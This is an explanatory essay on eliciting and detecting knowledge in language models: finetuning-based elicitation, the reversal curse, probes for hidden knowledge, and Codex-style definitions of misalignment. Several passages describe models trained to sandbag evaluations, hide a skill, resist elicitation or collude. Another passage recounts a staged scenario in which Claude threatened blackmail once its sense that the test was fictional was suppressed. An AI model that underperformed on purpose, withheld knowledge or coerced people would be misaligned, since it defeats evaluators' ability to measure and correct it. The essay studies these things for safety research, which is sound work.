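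Baobab's gain is a false alarm as evidence of sandbagging, but it may still correctly show that Baobab could do better than its first score. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* therefore recommends finetuning on the test itself more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Finetuning on a single example restored both sandbaggers' full performance wherever they were sandbagging. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) had also found that a few examples were effective on password-locked models. But one contest with two sandbaggers, both made from the same Llama model, is too small to give an error rate.

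### Memorised facts that finetuning does not bring out

In all these experiments, the model had a working skill that a password or cue could switch on. Finetuning can be much worse at finding facts, even in a model that nobody has trained to hide anything.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography gave the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. The models memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text leading up to a fact, they predicted the next word or fragment correctly more than 99% of the time.

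Allen-Zhu and Li then finetuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. This is the held-out design again, with facts chosen at random. On average the models answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of that average came from birth dates, which the models got right 33% of the time. Larger models, more passes through the biographies and many finetuning settings didn't solve the problem.

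The result changed completely when the original training data included several versions of each biography.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple probes to read facts from the model's internal activity as it read a biography. With one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time near the start, but almost always just before the employer appeared. The model seemed to infer the employer from the preceding sentences, as if being born on a certain day and attending a certain university implied working at Meta. A question that contains only the person's name doesn't supply those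 sentences. Birth dates were easier because they always came straight after the name. With five varied biographies per person, the probe could read nearly every fact from the start.

These models have an access failure: they store the employer's name but can produce it only after the opening sentences of the biography. A prompt containing those sentences would succeed where finetuning failed, but an experimenter who didn't have the biography wouldn't know what to write.

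It's hard to say how often this happens in large commercial models. Famous facts appear online in many different forms, which should make them easier to extract. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people improved answers about others who had only one. Mixing questions into the original training raised accuracy on held-out people to 86.6%, even with single biographies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same biographies, likewise treats varied text as crucial for learning facts rather than memorising sentences. The problem is probably worst for obscure facts, such as a detail in only one technical document.

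### Facts that a model can state but not use

In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li started with models that could state nearly every birth date and 98% of people's university subjects. They finetuned them to answer whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, which is a natural task B if task A is to state the month. One group of models was trained to answer immediately, while another was trained on examples of which about half gave the month before the answer.

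| People in the finetuning data | Answering at once | Writing the month first |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 60.4% | 77.8% |
| 10,000 | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 99.5% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The rule only labels each of the 12 months as even or odd, and the models already knew the months, but they still needed thousands of examples to apply the rule without writing the month first.

In a harder test, Allen-Zhu and Li ranked 100 university subjects by an invented measure of luck and asked models which of two people had the luckier subject. After finetuning on 50,000 people, the models were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 50.5% for guessing. They were still barely better than guessing after 2.5 million examples, and finetuning them beforehand to state the subjects made little difference. When they wrote down both subjects before answering, they scored 99.6%.

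These results suggest that the earlier invented experiment with odd and even years could mislead if run on a real model. In that experiment, M1 reached 80% on held-out events after finetuning on 200 others, but a real model could know every year and still stay close to 50% after so few examples. Its loss would stay near 1 bit for thousands of examples before improving, so its EDL could reach thousands of bits, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that finetuning had taught it the dates.

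One remedy is to let M1 write out fact A before it answers. The experimenter can then read A in M1's output instead of inferring it from success at B. The comparison is still useful if M1 gives a different answer when asked for A directly.

Even a small change to the direct question can affect whether a model answers correctly. Some models could give a full date such as "October 2, 1996" but failed when asked only for the year, which came last in the dates they had memorised. An experimenter who asked only for the year would have underestimated what they knew.

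Allen-Zhu and Li saw similar failures in GPT-4, which could correctly state the birth dates of 99% of the celebrities they tested. It was right 71.1% of the time when asked to compare the birth dates of people born between 1900 and 1950. For those born between 1900 and 1910, it scored 52.3%, little better than guessing. Newer models may do better, especially if they write out their reasoning before they answer.

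### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

A gain after finetuning is good evidence that the model already had the knowledge, if controls rule out that finetuning taught it. Finetuning often misses knowledge that a model has, so the absence of a gain is much weaker evidence that the model lacked it.

Suppose finetuning produces a clear gain in half of the models that have a particular piece of knowledge, but in only 2% of those that lack it. If we start by giving a model a 50% chance of having the knowledge, a gain raises that probability to about 96% (0.5 ÷ 0.52). Finding no gain lowers it only to about 34% (0.5 ÷ 1.48). But if finetuning produced a gain in 98% of the models that had the knowledge, finding no gain would lower the probability to 2%.

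A negative result is therefore only as informative as the method's success rate on knowledge of the same kind. That rate seems to be high for a password-locked skill when the experimenter has good demonstrations of it, but it was close to zero for most facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's single biographies. Nobody knows which of these cases an ordinary model resembles more. A model might also resist being trained to reveal a skill. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed this with models that had been trained to resist.

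### How developers use finetuning to set an upper limit

To show that a model is safe, developers have to rely on the weak kind of evidence. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that sets an upper limit on how well a deployed model will do at something dangerous. The developer chooses a measure of risk, builds a similar but safer task, gets the best performance it can on that task, and extrapolates.

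By 2024, according to Greenblatt and colleagues, major AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic planned to use finetuning for the third step. Anthropic had already done so when it evaluated Claude 3 for skills related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, using demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their results with weak demonstrations make such an evaluation less conclusive. The demonstrations might not have brought out any hidden skills that the earlier version lacked.

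Redwood Research breaks the argument for an upper limit into several claims, and the experiments above put pressure on each of them.

One claim is that a model that underperforms on the final test will also underperform on the finetuning tasks, where training can correct it. Splitting the tasks at random doesn't guarantee this. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks, with five used for training and five for testing. If the model hides only its ability to collude with other models, and collusion is one of the test tasks, the model is never trained on the task where it underperforms. Oak was a real model that hid just one skill.

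The developer also has to show that training penalises the model for underperforming. It can't show this if human graders can't recognise the model's best work, or if nobody can demonstrate work of that quality. The 2026 study is encouraging because it recovered full performance with supervisors weaker than the model. But its tasks were in maths, science and programming, where researchers can check final results against correct answers, and open-ended research is harder to grade.

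Finally, the training has to remove the underperformance. A model that underperforms on one question in a thousand is penalized very little for it during training, so the underperformance may persist. A safety margin can allow for small failures, but it won't help if a single success at the dangerous task is enough to cause harm. Finetuning may also be unable to bring out some abilities. Redwood Research gives the example of a future model that learns a job over a month of work. If it developed this ability by practicing learning over a few days, the developer may have no way to train the model to display it.

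Finetuning for every dangerous skill takes a lot of resources, so many evaluations could instead prompt a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to comply even with harmful requests. Redwood Research thinks this training can remove broad habits, such as an aversion to causing harm, but may miss underperformance limited to a few important tasks. In the UK contest, similar training stopped the models from refusing requests but didn't improve either sandbagger's scores, even though Cedar underperformed on many tasks. Earlier studies had more success, but Taylor and colleagues note that the training examples in those studies were often much closer to the tests.

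The AI Security Institute points out that outside evaluators often can't finetune a model because they don't have access to its training. For models that write long reasoning before they answer, finetuning on another model's demonstrations could also disrupt how they work. Finetuning could then lower the score it was supposed to raise, and the developer would set the upper limit too low.

Developers can test their own procedure by hiding a skill in a copy of the model and trying to recover it. Redwood Research thinks that success with several ways of hiding skills would be fairly strong evidence that the procedure works. But such a test can only show recovery up to a level that somebody has already seen the model reach, so developers can't use it to check for abilities that no prompt or training has ever brought out.

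## Why might a model use knowledge that it does not state?

Suppose an experimenter has ruled out shortcuts and teaching, so success at B shows that M1 holds A. M1 still answers direct questions about A incorrectly, even though nobody trained it to deny the fact, unlike the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained. This gap can have several causes other than withholding, and some of them are faults in the experiment.

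### Finetuning on B may have narrowed the model

If M1 has overfitted to three-digit sums, as Barnes feared, it may misread any question with a plus sign, so its wrong answers are worth reading. Answering 7 + 8 with "015" would be correct addition in the wrong format, but the format wouldn't explain an answer of 14.

Scores on unrelated tasks will reveal severe overfitting. If M answered 70% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly and M1 answers 30%, the finetuning has damaged much more than one-digit addition. A steady score doesn't rule out narrower overfitting, because general-knowledge questions contain no plus signs and so can't show whether the model now handles them differently. The experimenter should also test tasks similar to A that B doesn't train, such as two-digit sums.

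The same thing can happen with facts. In the example with historical dates, M1 learned to answer "odd" or "even", and it may keep giving those answers when someone asks for the year. The copy of M trained on shuffled answers learned the same format. If M could state 30% of the years, but M1 and the shuffled copy can each state only 5%, training on the format probably caused the drop.

Mixing other kinds of question into the finetuning data helps prevent this overfitting, because M1 then has to use each question to determine what kind of answer to give. The mixture must leave out the facts in the test, or M1 will learn them during finetuning. If M1 does better on A after mixed training, overfitting probably caused at least part of the gap.

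Overfitting weakens the within-model comparison but not the evidence from B. It can also hide an improvement in the before-and-after comparison. In the invented example, M and M1 both scored 62% on one-digit sums. Finetuning might have elicited some new correct answers from M1, and overfitting might have made it get just as many other sums wrong.

### The question may be badly put

Wording alone probably doesn't explain a large gap over many facts, although a clumsy question can make a model fail. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked each question in words close to the article's and again in more natural words, and found no significant difference in overall performance in any of 104 comparisons. One wording may still work for a particular fact where the other fails.

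The kind of answer requested seems to matter more. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) showed three open models a question with a proposed answer and measured how strongly each model favoured that answer. Asking for a written score, such as a number from 1 to 10, worked poorly. Asking whether the answer was correct and reading the probability the model gave to the word "True" worked substantially better.

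Barnes suggested in 2021 that a model's probabilities might match how often it is right, while the percentages it writes on request do not. Asking for a judgement in words therefore also tests whether the model can describe its probabilities, and a model can lack that skill and still have the knowledge.

The way a model produces its answer can also lower its accuracy slightly. A model usually picks the most likely next token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most likely answer overall. Gekhman and colleagues got 21.2% of answers correct with this method and 22.3% when they picked the most likely of 1,000 sampled answers.

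### The fact may work in only one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The training data included 30 wordings of each fact, always with the name and the description in the same order. The paper showed that a model trained this way may be able to name the film Barrington directed but unable to name the director when given the film.

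They then asked for the name, given the description. The largest model answered 96.7% of these questions correctly when the description had come first in training, and none when the name had come first. In the second case, the model also gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data, so its probabilities showed no trace of the knowledge either. But language models can easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so they don't fail because they can't understand that the two forms are equivalent.

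Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. Text about celebrities' parents usually names the celebrity first.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of the reversal curse in a simplified model. In this model, forward and reverse associations occupy different blocks of weights. Training on forward statements fills one block and leaves the other at zero, so the correct answer to a reverse question scores no higher than the alternatives. Berglund's team saw the same pattern in GPT-3's probabilities.

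Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the failure persists even with trillions of words of training text, in which most facts are still rare. They propose training on text in both directions, while keeping the words within each name in their original order.

Another remedy is to hide parts of a statement during training and make the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared this with ordinary next-word training. They trained the models on many facts in both directions and tested them on the reverse of facts that had appeared only forwards. Ordinary training still gave scores near 0%. With hidden words, a Gemma model with 4 billion weights scored 45% on invented celebrities, but 0% if the training never hid the name that the reverse question asked for.

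The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart even after successful training. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse, but in the Gemma model it couldn't distinguish that step from one between unrelated facts. They take this as a sign that the model had stored the fact and its reverse separately, though they can't rule out a more complicated link between them.

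This makes it risky to treat a fact and its reverse as the same task A. If B requires recalling a film from its director's name, but the direct question asks for the director of the film, M1 can pass B and fail A with nothing hidden. The experimenter should ask in the direction that B uses. Some statements have no valid reverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns. "Paris is a city" doesn't imply that the answer to "Name a city" must be Paris.

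The effect is much smaller in recent large models, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues looked at facts that a model could complete when given the preceding text of the article. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed the order. Reasoning before answering reduced the difference from 9 points to 2.

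Multiple-choice questions removed the disadvantage. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. They may be right, but the answer options could also let a model use the direction it already knows. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and one of the options is Oasis, the model can start from Oasis and recall where the band first played. Reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model propose bands and check each one.

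### The knowledge may not reach the model's speech

A network may have knowledge that it can use in its plans but not in what it says. Barnes compared this to the subconscious knowledge that helps people achieve things. People can't report such knowledge directly, and she thought they couldn't train themselves to report it either. Most cyclists, for example, couldn't explain how they keep their balance.

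Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the closest experimental parallel so far. The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that make Claude more likely to say a particular word later. They call these patterns together the J-space. Claude can report what is in the J-space, and editing it changes what Claude reports.

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern in the J-space with "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The network was still using the fact that the text was Spanish, through a route that the edit hadn't changed.

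The researchers created this split on purpose, and an unedited Claude names the language correctly. The experiment therefore shows that one network can use a fact and report it by separate routes, but it doesn't show that the routes often disagree. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper behind the post, describes a small set of reportable representations within a much larger amount of processing that the model can't report.

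The choice of B affects whether M1 could use A without being able to state it. When Anthropic removed the contents of the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. M1 could plausibly use A without being able to state it if B is a well-practised skill, such as continuing text in the right language. If B requires M1 to work out A and then reason from it, A probably passes through a form that M1 could report, so an access failure is a less likely explanation when M1 doesn't state A.

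### How much do models know beyond what they express?

Gekhman and colleagues tried to measure the difference, starting from a definition of knowledge that doesn't depend on a single answer. Take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and pair each correct answer with each wrong one. Some method then gives every answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is

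K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

A model with K = 1 ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one.

The value of K depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities the model gives to words, while internal methods can also use the activity inside the network. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

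One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. It had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| How the answers were scored | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
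| Probability of "True" when shown the answer | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Internal classifier | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The classifier was a linear probe that read the model's internal activity as it processed a question and a proposed answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on separate questions, mostly ones that the model could answer, so that it would learn how the model represents a correct answer rather than the answers themselves. The test then used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

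For every model and question type, the probe gave a higher K than any external method. The average relative difference was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. Asking Llama whether an answer was true revealed much of its hidden knowledge, which suggests that changing the format of a question can sometimes reveal knowledge that a probe would detect.

The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it. For 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. This result is more convincing if the probe also rejects unlikely wrong answers. Otherwise, it might favour answers just because they look different from the model's usual attempts.

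The probe's input always includes a proposed answer, so the probe can show only that the network recognises the answer. It doesn't show that the network retrieves the answer when it reads the question, or that the model uses the fact for anything. The downstream-task test can show that the model does use the fact, for example if M1 relies on the manufacturer of the B58 to complete some other task.

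These models had only 7 to 9 billion weights. Calderon and colleagues later studied much larger models without examining their internals, counting a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading an article up to where the fact appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts directly.

Part of that difference comes from the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four others, two of which were reverse questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, 99% of facts would count as encoded and only 66% as known, even though the tests were equally hard. Real errors are less independent, so the effect is smaller. GPT-5's 82.9% on direct questions is a fairer guide for the downstream-task test, and even by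 that measure the model didn't reliably state about one in six encoded facts.

Models' failures to recall encoded facts also aren't random. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and recalled 63.3% of those. For the most-visited fifth, it had encoded 99.5% and recalled 84.6% of those. When models designed for reasoning reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The questions didn't require a chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored.

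### Finding a fault without naming it

In an earlier experiment, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared what a model can judge with what it can explain. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they finetuned OpenAI models to summarise part of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws and write a critique pointing one out. They trained each model on all these tasks together, so a poor critique couldn't be the result of training only on judgement. In the downstream-task test's terms, naming the flaw is A and judging the summary is B.

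They put the three abilities on one scale by measuring the quality of the answers that each produces.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Generator (G) | The average quality of one answer |
| Discriminator (D) | The quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it judges less likely to be flawed |
| Critique (C) | The quality when the model writes two answers and people keep the one with the less serious valid critique |

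The models scored higher on discrimination and critique than on generation, except on tasks they couldn't do at all. For summaries, they also scored higher on discrimination than on critique, and that gap stayed about the same in larger models. The models could apparently detect flaws that their critiques didn't explain.

The researchers ran the same comparison on problems that a program could mark. D was higher than C for a logic puzzle in which the model had to satisfy a set of conditions, but C was higher than D for six-digit addition and reading comprehension. On those two tasks, the models at first seemed able to explain more flaws than they could detect.

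Saunders and colleagues explain that critiques get help from whoever checks them. A model's guesses can raise its score because the checker rejects the bad ones. Suppose one of two sums is wrong and the model's critique finds the wrong digit 60% of the time. The checker rejects every critique of the correct sum, so the critiques identify the wrong sum in 60% of pairs. Choosing at random in the remaining pairs brings the total to 80%, which is higher than the score of a discriminator that picks the correct sum in 75% of pairs.

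A positive gap doesn't prove that a model has unspoken knowledge of a flaw. The discriminator might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries often contain mistakes, without detecting the particular mistake. The models may also have been able to write better critiques but learned not to. They learned by imitating people, so they were unlikely to write a critique that no person would have written.

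This is why it makes sense for Saunders and colleagues to refer to knowledge that models "cannot or do not" articulate. "Cannot" means the model fails to access the knowledge, and "do not" means it withholds it. The gap between D and C would look the same in both cases.

### Separating access failure from withholding

An experimenter can vary the conditions under which M1 has to state A and see what changes its answers. An access failure should depend mainly on how the model learned the fact, while withholding may depend on the context of the question.

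| Change to the test of A | Expected result of an access failure | Expected result of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, format or direction | Better answers when the question resembles the training text | Better answers when the question no longer prompts the withholding |
| A few solved examples of A | Little change if the fact itself is out of reach | Improvement if the examples make correct answers the likely continuation |
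| Light finetuning on other questions of type A | Often little change on held-out facts | Often a large improvement on held-out facts |
| A different questioner or different stakes | No consistent change | A change if the withholding depends on them |

Calderon and colleagues asked about each fact in ten ways, including direct, reverse and multiple-choice questions, and collected eight answers to each question. A test of M1 could vary its questions in the same way. If M1 fails mostly on obscure facts and reverse questions, as the models they tested did, an access failure is the simpler explanation. That explanation is less likely if M1 fails just as often on famous facts that it uses easily in B.

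Solved examples, such as "3 + 4 = 7", can correct a misunderstanding about the format. If M1 was withholding answers because the prompt looked like a weak pupil's homework, the examples may also stop that by making the pupil seem good at sums. An improvement therefore shows that M1 could state the answer, but not why it didn't. To check how much of the improvement comes from clarifying the format, the experimenter can give M1 solved examples of one-digit subtraction instead.

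In light finetuning, the experimenter trains M1 on direct questions about some facts and then asks about others. This often reveals skills that researchers have trained models to hide. It failed in the reversal experiments, where nobody had trained the models to hide anything. Berglund and colleagues included other facts in both orders to help GPT-3 generalise, but its score on reverse questions stayed at about 0%. A lack of improvement is therefore some evidence of an access failure, although a model that hides each fact separately could give the same result.

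An improvement is also ambiguous, because finetuning may repair an access failure by teaching M1 to state knowledge that it could previously only use. The number of examples needed is some evidence of whether this happened. If a dozen examples restore hundreds of unrelated facts, finetuning probably removed a general habit of not stating them. If the improvement takes thousands of examples, M1 may have been learning how to retrieve the facts.

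A more direct test of withholding is to change who asks or what is at stake. The experimenter could tell M1 in one version that a high score will delay its release, and in another that a low score will. If M1 withholds knowledge in response to the stakes, its scores should move in opposite directions, whereas a sentence that only distracts it should affect both scores similarly. With 200 questions per version and scores around 60%, chance alone can produce a difference of about 10 points, so detecting small effects requires more questions.

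Anthropic found that a related change affected behaviour, though not answers to factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in a staged scenario, and its J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" as it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for those words, it sometimes threatened blackmail. A model that recognises every version of a test as a test might withhold A in all of them, in which case changing the stated stakes would not reveal the withholding.

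Comparing the model with one that has had less training can help with that problem. Berglund and colleagues worried that GPT-4 might avoid questions about celebrities' families because OpenAI had trained it to protect people's privacy. So they tested Llama models that hadn't been trained as assistants, and found that these too were much better at naming the parent than the child. This makes privacy training a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the Llama models weren't earlier versions of GPT-4. An experimenter with access to M's own pretrained version could make a closer comparison.

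An experimenter with access to the network can also look at what is active while M1 gives its wrong answer. If the pattern for "15" is strong in the J-space as M1 writes 14, the answer was available for M1 to report, which is strong evidence against an access failure. Not finding the pattern is weaker evidence for one, because the basic method covers only concepts that correspond to a single word or fragment in the model's vocabulary, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as an incomplete picture of what a model can report.

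## When does the gap count as misalignment?

In 2021 Barnes called a finetuned model misaligned if it uses knowledge in task B that it doesn't give when asked directly in task A. The Codex paper, which she co-wrote, defines misalignment as requiring more than such a gap.

### The Codex definition

Chen and colleagues gave three conditions that together are sufficient for what they call intent misalignment:

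- Preference: the user would prefer a different output from the one the model gives.
- Ability: the model is capable of giving the preferred output.
- Recognition: the model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants that output from situations where the user wants the one it gave.

A model that fails because it can do no better is incompetent in their terms, and not misaligned.

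Suppose M1 adds three-digit numbers well but writes 14 when a user asks for 7 + 8. The user almost certainly wants 15, though a user writing a novel might want a weak pupil's answer. M1's scores don't show which answer the user wants, so the experimenter has to make this clear in the question, for example by asking for the correct answer.

Success at three-digit sums is evidence that M1 holds the answer to 7 + 8, so the gap bears on ability. But M1 must also be able to write 15 when asked this question, and in an access failure it can't. The experimenter therefore has to rule out an access failure before the gap can establish even the ability condition.

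Testing whether M1 recognizes what a user wants requires a separate experiment. One could collect 200 prompts, half from users who want the right answer and half from users who want a plausible mistake, finetune M1 to label some of them by what the user wants, and test it on the rest. This is another downstream-task test, applied to users' wishes instead of sums, so it needs the same controls to check whether finetuning taught M1 the distinction.

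Barnes also used a looser standard. In a plan for measuring "obvious misalignment", she counted any incorrect answer if someone could show that the model knew the right one in another context. By that standard, the gap alone counts as misalignment. The standard also covers GPT-4's failure to name a celebrity when given a parent's name, which looks like a limit on recall, so it is useful for counting failures but a poor way to identify their causes.

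### The buggy-code experiment of 2021

Chen and colleagues tested their definition on Codex with 158 hand-written programming problems. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early or a single mistyped character. Such code compiles and often runs without an error message but gives the wrong result.

They then put three example problems with solutions before the problem that Codex had to solve. The solutions were all correct in one version and all buggy in another, while a further version had no examples. They chose the examples at random from the 30 problems, excluding the one being tested. Some prompts also included the instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

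Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. An instruction to write correct code helped a little but didn't close the gap, which was larger for larger models. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones.

Chen and colleagues argued that this was misalignment by applying each condition in turn. The instruction made clear what the user wanted. Codex wrote code with fewer bugs after correct examples, which showed that it was able to do so. For the recognition condition, they assumed that someone could easily finetune the model to detect the instruction.

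"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" treats a robustness failure as the most important rival explanation. On this account, Codex can't write good code after a buggy prompt because the input is unfamiliar. The paper considers this unlikely to matter much, because the public code that Codex learned from contains plenty of poor code and the bugs were designed to be of common kinds.

That argument is reasonable but indirect. It shows that Codex was familiar with buggy code, but not that it could write good code straight after buggy code, which is the ability in question. A more direct test would have been to finetune Codex on a few buggy prompts followed by correct solutions, then try it on new problems.

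The growth of the gap is also weaker evidence of misalignment than it seems. Chen and colleagues looked for problems that get worse as models improve, because a simple lack of skill should shrink. But the gap in percentage points can grow even if buggy examples reduce every model's success rate by the same proportion. If that reduction is a third, a model that solves 3% of problems loses one percentage point, and a model that solves 30% loses ten.

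### Similar experiments on newer models

The closest recent counterpart tests coding agents, which are models that can search a project's files, edit them and run programs. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) made 20 pairs of project versions from real C and C++ projects and gave five current models the same task in both versions of each pair. They removed some code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw, which an attacker could use to crash the program, and asked the agent to write the missing code. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other.

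All five models wrote secure code less often in the insecure version. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

Part of this difference must come from the secure version helping the agent, which can copy the missing check from nearby code. The C and C++ tasks have no neutral version to compare with. In a second experiment, agents wrote small web applications either alone or beside finished ones. Working beside insecure applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 points on average, while working beside secure ones raised it by 4.4. More than half of the difference in that experiment therefore came from the secure applications helping.

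Sun and colleagues found better evidence of ability when they added one sentence asking for good security practice. GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the insecure C and C++ projects rose from 42% to 68%, even though the sentence gave no hint of where the flaw lay or how to avoid it. So in roughly a quarter of attempts, the agent was able to write secure code among insecure code but did not do so by default. This evidence comes from the same setting as the failure, and it also suggests that the agent can act on what the user wants.

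Another instruction, similar to the one from 2021, was to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. It narrowed the difference for all five models but did not eliminate it for any of them.

Among the web applications, some insecure neighbours had only types of flaw that the new application could not have. If bad code simply made the agents perform worse, these neighbours should have done harm too, but their effects were small and inconsistent.

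Sun and colleagues then asked three of the agents whether the insecure C and C++ code they had just written contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases, but they seldom mentioned it unasked. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the problem in its closing message to the user for 11.8% of its insecure answers, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These reviews show that the agents had the relevant knowledge, but not that they noticed the flaw while writing, because the question itself directed their attention to bugs.

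When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similarly flawed code 76.5% of the time. Such explanations are weak evidence on their own, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds numbers was wrong. But the agents' explanations at least agree with what happened when the researchers changed the surrounding code.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, found a similar effect from code that a programmer has disabled by turning it into a comment. They inserted defective disabled code into 1,000 Python files and had two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, complete the files. The assistants produced more defects than when the files contained random disabled code or none. Telling them to ignore the disabled code reduced the defects by at most 21.84%. Programmers have usually rejected the code they disable, so the prompt arguably gave the assistants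 a reason to avoid the defect.

*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) reports a gap that looks more like the one in the downstream-task test. Code models often wrote the buggy version of a line even though the corrected version scored higher on one measure, the lowest probability the model gave to any token in the line. The gap could come from picking one likely token at a time, which also made Gekhman and colleagues' models miss a few correct answers.

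Other studies of buggy code provide weaker evidence of misalignment because they also make the task harder, so their results don't show that the models could have done better. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), pass rates dropped below 5% when the unfinished program already contained a potential bug, which the model had to work around or rewrite. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 completed 45.42% of ordinary lines correctly but only 22.89% of lines in bug-prone code. Programmers had also made mistakes in the bug-prone code, perhaps because it was difficult.

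### Users want several things at once

A commenter on Barnes's call for research objected that the definition applies to only one quality of an output at a time. A user may want code to work and also to be short, clear, elegant and free of profanity. A model that fails on one of these may still have struck the best balance it could. To show misalignment, the experimenter would need to show that the model could have done better overall and that it understood how the user weighs these qualities. The commenter thought the Codex result would probably meet this higher standard.

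Barnes accepted that the definition implicitly assumes "all else being equal", but she didn't expect this to change many conclusions. She said that ideally one would compare the answer the user would consider best with every worse answer, though narrower categories are simpler to analyse.

The objection is somewhat persuasive for the experiments with coding agents, because programmers like new code to resemble the old. When Sun and colleagues told the agents to follow the project's structure and style, the difference between secure and insecure projects widened to between 39 and 55 points. A user who asks for a consistent style surely doesn't want the agent to omit a safety check because the existing code omits it. Still, that instruction gives the agent a reason to copy, so the results without it are better evidence of misalignment.

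The problem arises mainly when accuracy competes with something else, as when a patient wants a short explanation of a diagnosis but the accurate one takes a page. It largely does not affect simple facts, because an answer of 15 is just as short and polite as an answer of 14.

### Can the model tell what the user wants?

Barnes herself pointed out that recognition is hard to establish from individual examples, because even a random classifier will be right on some of them. If a model guesses at random which of two things each user wants, it will be right for about half of the users, so presenting ten correct guesses does not show that the model recognizes what users want.

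The remedy is to score the model on every case, including users who want what is usually the worse output. Chen and colleagues' prompts included no such users. For example, a teacher preparing a debugging exercise wants subtle bugs, and a model that meets the recognition condition should be able to tell the teacher's request from an ordinary one.

Barnes also sketched a way to handle many qualities at once. People label whether each of a model's outputs met the user's intent, and the researcher finetunes the model on a small set of these labels. The researcher then measures misalignment by how often the model writes something it would itself classify as a failure. Each label covers the whole output, so nobody has to list the qualities one by one.

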